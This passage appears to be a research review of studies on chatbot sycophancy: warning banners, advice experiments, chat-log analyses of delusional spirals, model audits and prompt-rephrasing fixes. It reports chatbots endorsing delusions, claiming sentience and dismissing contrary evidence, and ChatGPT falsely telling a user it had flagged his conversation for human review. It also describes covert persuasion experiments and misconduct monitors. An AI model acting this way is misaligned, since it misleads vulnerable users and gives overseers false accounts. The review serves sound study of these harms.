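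The banner experiment shows no sign that the banners seriously backfired among users. For all three banners, the intervals exclude a harmful effect larger than 0.12 on users' belief that they were right or on their intention to repair the relationship.

### Why lower trust may not reduce influence

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while sycophancy influences them through feelings, such as the sense of being understood and cared for. The banners did not change those feelings. They also cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, which found that flattery can influence people who recognise it as insincere. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

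But in the political experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did. Feelings may matter more in a personal quarrel, where a person's view of herself is at stake. The banner experiment cannot settle this, since every participant talked to the same warm and agreeable chatbot.

People may also assume that a general warning applies to others. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias exists but doubt that it affects them. DISARM's tags would avoid this problem because they marked replies the participant had just received. The tags' larger effect is consistent with this explanation, but also with the other explanations.

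The suggestion with the least support in the data is that a label gives people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. People who saw the sycophancy or harm banner were less willing to use the chatbot again and, if anything, slightly less sure that they had been in the right.

A simpler explanation is that the banners were weak. In the DISARM experiment, the disclosures raised perceived bias by a *d* of 0.67 and reduced the shift in belief by 0.50, about three-quarters as much. If the same ratio held for the banners, a fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity would lower people's belief that they were in the right by about 0.08. The estimates for the sycophancy and harm banners were 0.08 and 0.09. The match could be a coincidence, because the tasks and measures were different, and the results for intention to repair fit this explanation less well. Still,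 the main results can be explained without assuming that trust and influence are separate, so a label that reduced trust much more might also reduce influence.

Such a label could also make people distrust good advice. In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after the conversation and the explanation that followed it. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more among people who had seen the disclosures.

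The banners also did not supply what the chatbot left out. In earlier experiments on personal disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. In the banner experiment, the researchers also told the chatbot not to suggest any action unless the participant asked about it, so it would not bring up apologising on its own. A participant who distrusted the replies would still have had to think of the other person's perspective and the option of apologising herself.

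If this is the main obstacle, a notice that the other person's reasons have not come up yet should work better than a general warning about sycophancy. Like Enke's reminder, it would draw the reader's attention to something missing that they could at least partly fill in. Neither the banner experiment nor the DISARM experiment tested such a notice.

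## Experiments that compare AI advice with no AI advice

Measuring how sycophancy itself affects people's views, and not only how a label does, requires comparing it with another kind of advice. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale of how far they had been in the right, people averaged about 5.2 after the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower after the endorsing chatbot.

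These gaps do not show that people would have been better off without a chatbot, because both groups talked to one. People's average rating of how right they were was 5.2 with the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one, but either chatbot could have caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply after imagining themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The gaps were larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points, but the comparison was again with a critical reply.

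### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger, and estimating a tax bill. After reading a task, participants said which of two directions they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

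The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and came in two versions. The ordinary version had instructions to hold a short, friendly conversation. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The table shows each version's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
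|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 (no clear change) |
| Gap in their confidence about which side the right answer was on | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about one's own choice, in the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Without a chat, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. The two sides moved towards each other by similar amounts, even though the chatbot's arguments mostly supported each participant's leaning.

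Two conversations about a shared fund show how one-sided advice can still influence people. Each of three players had $3, and whatever they paid into the fund grew by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant who was leaning towards paying in little talked to the ordinary chatbot. It agreed that this made sense, but suggested 40–50% as a middle option and worked out what everyone would get if they all contributed. The participant paid in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning paid in nothing after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised the participant's instincts and did no calculations.

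The other conversations with the ordinary chatbot fit this pattern. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing considerations, stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. Choices did not converge more in longer chats, which suggests that extra thinking time was not the main cause. These findings are correlational, because participants' own messages influenced what the chatbot told them.

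People would also converge if a chatbot gave everyone the same bad advice, so convergence alone doesn't show that the advice helped. The fall in errors is better evidence, but it comes from only the seven tasks with a correct answer. That is a narrow basis for Conlon and Schwardmann's conclusion that current AI advice tends to improve judgement. Among tasks with a moral side, such as giving to a stranger, the estimated convergence was only 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

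The more sycophantic chatbot made each side more confident that the right answer lay in the direction it had first favoured, though it did not push their choices further apart. It also did less to reduce errors. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its effect on errors shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is a sign of belief distortion, and a study that measured only choices would have missed it.

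### Whether the result applies to other chatbots

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey used a slightly different measure of convergence, on which the experiment's result was 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers also answered questions about sycophancy first, which may have led them to expect harm.

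The researchers also tested 102 other models. About three-quarters gave less one-sided first replies than the ordinary chatbot, and all gave less one-sided first replies than the more sycophantic version, which was the one that increased confidence. The convergence therefore probably holds for most current chatbots on tasks like these. However, first replies do not show how a model behaves after hours of conversation.

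Participants did not want more sycophancy than the ordinary chatbot offered. They rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although this last difference was only marginally significant. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people were 13% more willing to return to the endorsing chatbot. The results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared strong agreement with moderate agreement. If people like agreement only up to a point, companies have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic but may lose users by making them much more critical.

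Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek AI advice mostly where it does the least good. Participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks that have a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral tasks.

### Do users discount the agreement they expect?

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with their discounting model, in which users subtract the slant they expect. They note in support that choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.10 among the rest, who may not know how much slant to expect.

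The choices alone cannot confirm this explanation. In their model, the result for the ordinary chatbot could mean that users gave its advice about a fifth of the weight in their decisions and corrected perfectly for its slant. It could equally mean that they gave the advice half the weight and did not correct at all, if the chatbot shifted its answer towards each user by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

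Another possible explanation is that frequent users converge more than infrequent users just because they rely more on AI. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one left the gap between people with opposite leanings 0.23 standard deviations wider among weekly users and 0.06 wider among the others. In the model, this change depends on how much weight people give the advice, not on how much slant they expect. The estimates for these subgroups are too imprecise to show whether this explanation is right.

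The label experiments separately test whether users already correct enough for a chatbot's slant. A warning should make them correct more if they now correct too little, and should change nothing if they already correct by the right amount. The chatbot in the banner experiment took the user's side throughout, so people used to ordinary chatbots would probably have expected too little slant, and the sycophancy banner should have reduced the chatbot's influence. But the banner lowered people's belief that they were in the right by only about 0.08 standard deviations, if at all.

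The banner's estimated effect is only about an eighth of the gap between the endorsing and critical chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Their confidence interval implies that this gap was about 0.6 standard deviations. Such a weak effect is consistent with the discounting model, since the banner did not tell users how much to discount the chatbot's responses. But the banner also made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, which suggests that some users had not already fully allowed for its sycophancy.

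Other results are harder to reconcile with full discounting. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people rated sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which users who were consciously correcting for bias would not be expected to do. They might still have learned from experience to give little weight to a chatbot's agreement, without thinking of it as bias. Participants in Enke's number task knew exactly how the source selected what it showed them, yet on average they made only about half the necessary correction. Partial discounting would also fit the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

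Telling people that a text comes from an AI does not appear to reduce its influence on them. In one experiment with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its sycophancy affected their judgements just as much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from more than 1,500 Americans. Most believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive with or without them. Neither disclosure told people which way the text was slanted, so they had no particular bias to correct for.

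If users rely on experience to correct for sycophancy, they will be most vulnerable to it when a company makes its chatbot more sycophantic without telling them, because their expectations will be out of date until they notice the change.

### Political attitudes

Rathje and colleagues also tested ordinary chatbots, although their best-known findings concern chatbots with special instructions. According to Hedrih, the first experiment divided 1,083 people among four groups. One group discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that had no added instructions, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. The fourth group used a chatbot but received no political advice, because they talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, with abortion, immigration or universal healthcare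 as the political topic.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that the validating chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the standard chatbots as having no effect. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, since each group in the first experiment had only about 270 people, assuming the groups were equal in size.

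*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which people discussed issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy with an AI instructed either to strengthen or to weaken their stated views. Compared with a non-political conversation, the attempts to weaken views lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. The latter result conflicts with what Rathje and colleagues found for validating chatbots. Both studies found that being challenged makes people less certain, so comparing an agreeable chatbot with a critical one will tend to exaggerate the harm done by agreement.

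### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All the conversations described above were short, and a small effect could grow with repetition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated exposure to a different kind of influence, covert persuasion. In the study, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used a purpose-built chatbot service for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the same service without those instructions. At the end, some of the second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their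 view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the final survey had been a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never saw it do so. The researchers had chosen a topic that could come up naturally in many conversations. After five weeks, they added economic news and suggested questions to the service because too few people had encountered the arguments.

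The arguments were also weak when they did appear. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even after adjusting for people who never encountered the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Some participants' earlier conversations suggested that the subject would come up often. These participants received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations suggested it would come up least, but their attitudes did not change more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

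These results are a reason for caution about survey experiments in which researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. They do not show that sycophancy is harmless over eight weeks, because the chatbot argued against what people believed. It also had to wait for a suitable point in the conversation, whereas a sycophantic chatbot responds to opinions the user has just raised. Someone who worries about vaccines may bring them up every day, and would then get far more mentions than the two or three that participants averaged here.

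Participants in the comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so any ordinary sycophancy was present in both groups and would not show up as a difference between them. The experiment measured the effect of adding secret instructions to a chatbot, and its results don't show whether people's beliefs would have been more accurate without a chatbot.

Users may also react differently to the two kinds of influence. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Agreement is less likely to put people off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support and changed how they approached their closest relationships. Repeated sycophancy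 can therefore affect people over several weeks, although feeling differently about talking to friends is not the same as holding a false belief. A direct test of belief distortion would have people repeatedly discuss one disputed subject with an ordinary chatbot for weeks, and compare them with a similar group that did not use one.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Compared with no relevant advice, ordinary chatbots narrowed the gap between people's choices in the economic tasks and had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Harm appeared mainly with chatbots that researchers had instructed to agree with users, and mainly in how sure people were. The experiments on personal conflicts compared agreeable advice only with critical advice, so it is unclear from them whether the same pattern holds for such conflicts.

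Much of the remaining difference is probably due to how much useful new information the chatbot could give the user. Most participants in the economic tasks had never faced those exact decisions, so even a one-sided chatbot could supply a calculation or a risk they had overlooked. People who argue about gun control have usually heard the main points on both sides. In a personal quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it cannot report how the other person saw things. A sycophantic chatbot should therefore do the least harm when it gives the user useful new information, which the default chatbot in the 2-4-6 puzzle seldom did.

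A group's average can also move towards the other side while some of its members become more extreme. Suppose that 70 of every 100 participants with the same leaning moved 0.4 standard deviations towards the other side, and the remaining 30 moved 0.55 further away from it. The average would shift towards the other side by about 0.11, the same shift that Conlon and Schwardmann observed. Their experiment cannot show how many people the chatbot made more extreme, because nobody made the same decision both with and without it.

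Rare severe cases are even harder to detect. If a chatbot pushed one user in a thousand further in the direction they already leaned, by three standard deviations, the average would change by only 0.003 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the standard error in the main result. A sample of 1,510 people would contain one or two such users. Even if it contained none, the true rate could be as high as about one in 500. A four-minute chat about a small sum of money is also unlikely to start a delusional spiral in anyone. The average effect is good evidence about most people who ask for advice on an ordinary decision, but it provides almost no evidence about the few who talk to a chatbot for weeks about a belief that has taken over their lives.

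## Chat logs and audits of deployed chatbots

Records of real conversations include the rare, severe cases that a four-minute experiment would miss. But they lack a comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have come to believe if the chatbot had answered differently.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The participants came through a survey, journalists and a support group called the Human Line Project. Where the logs identified the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

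The researchers could not read every message closely, so they defined 28 behaviours and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, score each message for those behaviours. They compared 560 of its labels with the majority view of three human raters. The labels matched the majority view 77.9% of the time, but were much more reliable for some behaviours than for others.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
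|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None flagged |

If human raters confirmed labels at the same rate throughout the logs, the chatbots would have affirmed users in about 54% of messages and attributed grand significance to them in only about 12%. These corrected figures are rough because the samples were small. The paper's overall figure for sycophancy (more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another) is also hard to interpret because it includes restating the user's words, which does not necessarily involve agreement.

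The chatbots in these conversations often endorsed impossible ideas or claimed to be conscious, so they were not factual sycophants, and a factual-only rule would have removed many of their claims. The logs provide much less information about selective evidence. The category for explaining away contrary evidence includes cherry-picking only when the message explicitly discusses other evidence, so a reply that omitted a relevant study without saying so would not count.

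Contrary evidence from outside the conversation did not always help. One participant, who believed that a chatbot was sentient, showed it articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, impartial outside evidence would pull a user towards the truth, but this participant let the chatbot interpret the evidence.

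All 19 logs contain signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs without them. The researchers also had no logs from ordinary users, whom chatbots may affirm just as often. The participants' mental health before they used a chatbot is largely unknown. For each of 15 participants, Gemini flagged at least five messages as mentioning a mental disorder the participant had or believed they had, but this doesn't show when any illness began. Researchers therefore can't tell from the logs whether a chatbot made someone delusional or the person was already delusional when they started using it.

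### How user and chatbot influence each other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses almost the same set of messages to test whether the chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. According to the automatic labels, 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. The researchers also looked at the order of the messages, because this difference alone does not show who influenced whom.

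Their model keeps a running total for each of four paths: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each one's influence on their own later messages. Every message that endorses a delusion adds to the totals for its sender's two paths, and each total then shrinks by a fixed proportion per turn. For the user's next message, the prediction is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + *b*₁ × (total from chatbot) + *b*₂ × (total from user)

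The *b* values measure the strength of each influence. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's next message. The researchers chose the strengths and decay rates that made the observed sequence of labels most probable, and let baselines and strengths differ between people.

They then fitted a one-way version of the model, without the path from chatbot to user, and it fitted significantly worse. With about 390,000 messages, even a weak influence could produce a significant difference, so the estimated sizes of the influences are more informative.

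| Path | Turns for influence to halve | Average multiplier of the odds | Messages where the odds rose at least 7.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| User to own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 | 25.8% |

The multipliers come from converting the paper's average log-odds. A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect, but it faded fastest. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. This fits an observation by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) summarises her as explaining that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that what they are saying has become absurd and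 to correct course.

If these estimates reflect real influence, a warning acts on one of the weaker paths, from chatbot to user, and making the chatbot less inclined to echo the user's latest message acts on another. Targeting the strongest path would mean stopping the chatbot from building on its own earlier mistakes, for example by having a fresh copy of the model assess the user's claim without seeing the earlier replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* recommends testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply and checking for gradual escalation across turns.

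Starting a new conversation would also remove the old replies, unless the product's memory carried them over or the user brought them back. One participant in the chat-log study asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several new conversations.

Timing is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. If a conversation turns to a mystical theory, the user and the chatbot may both produce delusional messages for many turns because of the topic, and the analysis could wrongly count this as influence. The automatic labels could add to the problem because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages each time, so one misleading passage could have affected several labels in a row.

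The half-lives describe what people wrote. Someone can stop mentioning a belief for twenty messages and still hold it, so the short half-lives do not mean that delusions fade within a few turns.

### What Allan Brooks suspected and what the chatbot told him

In May 2025, Allan Brooks began to believe, falsely, that he had made a mathematical discovery, and the belief took over his life for about three weeks. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to analyse the transcripts of his conversations with ChatGPT, which are more than a million words long. ChatGPT had told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he could not die.

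His scepticism was tested most clearly after he had realised that these ideas were false. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks doubted this and asked if it was telling the truth. It assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked again a few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

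None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged a conversation. Brooks had good reason to be suspicious and asked the right question, but he asked the system he suspected, and as a user he could not check its claims about OpenAI's internal systems. Expertise may not solve this problem, since Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own knowledge while reading the conversation.

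Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, it sent a second reply with a general warning that chatbots can make things up, which he had already learned from painful experience, and said that OpenAI encourages users "to approach ChatGPT critically".

Automatic monitoring might have detected the problem earlier. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers, programs that label features of a conversation such as whether the chatbot validates the user. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's transcripts. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, they flagged more than 85% for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. OpenAI had not committed to using the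 classifiers in practice and, according to Futurism, had not said whether it was using them.

These results show that the classifiers could detect something in this conversation, but not that they could distinguish it from others, which depends on how often they flag harmless conversations. A user who asks a chatbot to help plan a birthday party might also receive unwavering agreement. Brooks's case suggests that a monitor should look for a pattern that continues over many messages, because a single agreeable reply is ordinary.

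### How common such conversations are

A monitor's usefulness depends on how rare the conversations are that it is meant to detect, and published case counts do not show this. Fortune (2025) reported at least 17 cases of delusional spirals, and the Human Line Project has documented almost 300, but neither figure comes with the number of people who used chatbots without such trouble. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. This count does not give a rate either, because clinicians had not asked every patient about chatbots in a standard way.

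The best-known rate comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate is based on signs in what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. It includes people who were already ill and people whom ChatGPT helped, so it doesn't measure how many delusions the product caused. It may also miss people who calmly discuss a false theory for weeks.

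Outsiders cannot easily check such estimates. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

OpenAI's figure shows why monitoring is difficult. Suppose a monitor caught 85% of the users in this group and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it would flag about 60 correctly and 1,000 incorrectly, so only about one alert in 18 would be right. A company could still use these alerts to trigger a mild response, such as having a second model check the next reply, but they would be a poor basis for suspending accounts or contacting relatives.

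### The app and the programming interface

Researchers usually test chatbots through a programming interface (API), which lets software send many messages automatically. Most people use an app or website, where the company can add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of access for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be drawn into delusions but would not steer the conversation toward them. The 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, started from 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine contracts and apparent signs in everyday noise.

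Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

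GPT-4o scored considerably worse through the API than in the app that people were using. For GPT-5, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. In the app, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than a third as much as GPT-4o, but it was still about half as sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The true number is lower, because the score counts a strong instance two or three times. The graders also agreed poorly on what counted as sycophancy, so small differences in that row mean little.

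In the first few turns in the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes to a similar degree, but in the second half of the conversations GPT-4o did both far more than GPT-5. GPT-4o often referred people to outside help from the start, most often around the fourth turn, and did so less later, whereas GPT-5 made few referrals at first and more as the conversation went on. Testing only the opening replies would have missed most of GPT-5's advantage on delusions and made GPT-4o look better at referring people to help.

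The results also depended on the date. The researchers compared their October 2025 API tests with August results from the SpiralBench benchmark, which used the same opening messages. In August, GPT-5 scored about ten times as high on harmful behaviours as on protective ones. By October, it scored much higher on protective behaviours. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which makes a difference in testing methods a less likely explanation. GPT-5's API name stayed the same, so a regulator relying on the August audit would have had no warning that it was out of date.

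### Newer models in the same conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 of the users. After each user message, the researchers gave a model the real conversation so far and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behaviour for which they had chosen the excerpt.

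The test measures the kind of recovery that the mutual-influence study recommends examining. Another chatbot wrote the earlier replies, but they appear in the model's history as its own. The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour, and the date of the tested version where its name includes one.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Gave grand significance | Affirmed or encouraged |
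|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 18.5% | 23.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.7% | 45.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 32.1% | 38.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 1.2% | 6.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 18.5% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 29.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 54.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 82.8% |
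| Grok 4.20 (March 2026) | 62.3% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Original chatbot replies | 85.4% | 81.8% | 97.9% |

The last row is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when it answered the same messages again, so its new results are a fairer baseline for judging later models.

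By that standard, GPT-5.4 improved greatly. It endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, even when the chat history was full of endorsements, so a chatbot doesn't have to continue a delusion that it appears to have started. But newer models are not always better. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than the much older GPT-4o, which did so twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a similar split in a separate test by researchers in New York and London. Grok and Gemini encouraged delusions in that test, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did not.

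GPT-5.4 still affirmed or encouraged the user in 61.7% of the replies in the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Some of this was probably appropriate, since the category includes reassuring someone in distress. But training that stops a chatbot from endorsing false claims can evidently leave it validating users much of the time. The test also cannot show whether GPT-5.4 presented facts selectively, because no category covers leaving facts out without saying so.

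Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. With 350 earlier messages added to the excerpt, it failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Every 100 added messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient, by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown these behaviours. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. They tested longer histories only on GPT-5.4, so models with higher rates on short excerpts could be more or less sensitive to length.

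Real conversations can be far longer than either version of the test. Ten of the 19 people in the chat-log study had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages.

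## Tests of changes to the conversation

A single agreeable reply to Allan Brooks would have given a reader little reason for alarm, and the chat logs suggest that a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. A safeguard that changes the conversation itself must therefore make the choice of evidence independent of the user's opinion, so that people who doubt the flu shot and people who trust it get the same facts when they ask the same question. It must also detect drift, a growing one-sidedness that becomes visible only over many messages.

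If a chatbot's replies did not depend on the user's opinions, the naive user would be right to assume so. In Chandra and colleagues' model, this independence corresponds to a sycophancy rate of zero. At that rate, users rarely become sure of the falsehood, however many facts the chatbot can choose from. Users would not need to know about sycophancy or work out how far to discount a reply, as they must when they read a warning.

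### Turning statements into questions

People often reveal an opinion to a chatbot by making a statement instead of asking a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how much this matters. They used 40 yes-or-no questions without a clear right answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten statements about the same claim, half affirming it and half denying it. Some were plain statements, while others expressed a belief or a conviction in the first person ("I believe") or the third ("the user believes").

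GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two AI graders scored every reply from 0 to 15 for features such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale than replies to questions, which scored close to zero.

The paper's estimates, converted into odds, give a plain statement about 16 times the odds of a higher sycophancy score than a question. Presenting the claim as someone's belief multiplied the odds by another 2.4. Replacing belief with conviction raised them by only about 10%, and using the first person instead of the third raised them by about 25%. How sure the user sounded therefore mattered much less than whether she stated a view at all. But part of the gap between questions and statements comes from the measure itself, because a neutral question contains no opinion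 for the reply to agree with.

The researchers then tested three ways to make replies to statements less sycophantic. The table compares each with a control in which the model repeated the statement and answered it.

| What happened to the user's statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score (control = 1) |
|---|---|
| The model answered it "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| The model rephrased it as a question, then answered the question | 0.38 |
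| One model rephrased it as a question, and another answered without seeing the statement | 0.19 |

Rephrasing the user's statement as a question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. When the same model rephrased and answered, the user's opinion was still in its context. Rephrasing worked best when a second model, which was not given the user's opinion, wrote the answer. This roughly halved the odds of a sycophantic answer again. The UK AI Security Institute's general summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, recommends that developers add a rephrasing instruction and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X.

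All these results come from single-turn conversations whose replies no users read, and the graders did not check which facts a reply included or omitted. The rephrasing instruction also leaves existing questions unchanged, so "Why is the flu shot so dangerous?" would still assume that the shot is dangerous. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing could subtly change what a user meant or produce evasive answers when the user needs clear guidance.

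A simple instruction may work better on questions with a right answer. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Telling the model to be truthful reduced sycophantic answers from 9.6% to 2.1%. A more complicated system, which adjusted the model's behaviour during the conversation, reduced them to 1.4%. The difference was three answers out of 437, too few to show that the added complexity was worthwhile. This test, too, measured only the model's answers.

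### Selecting evidence without the user's opinion

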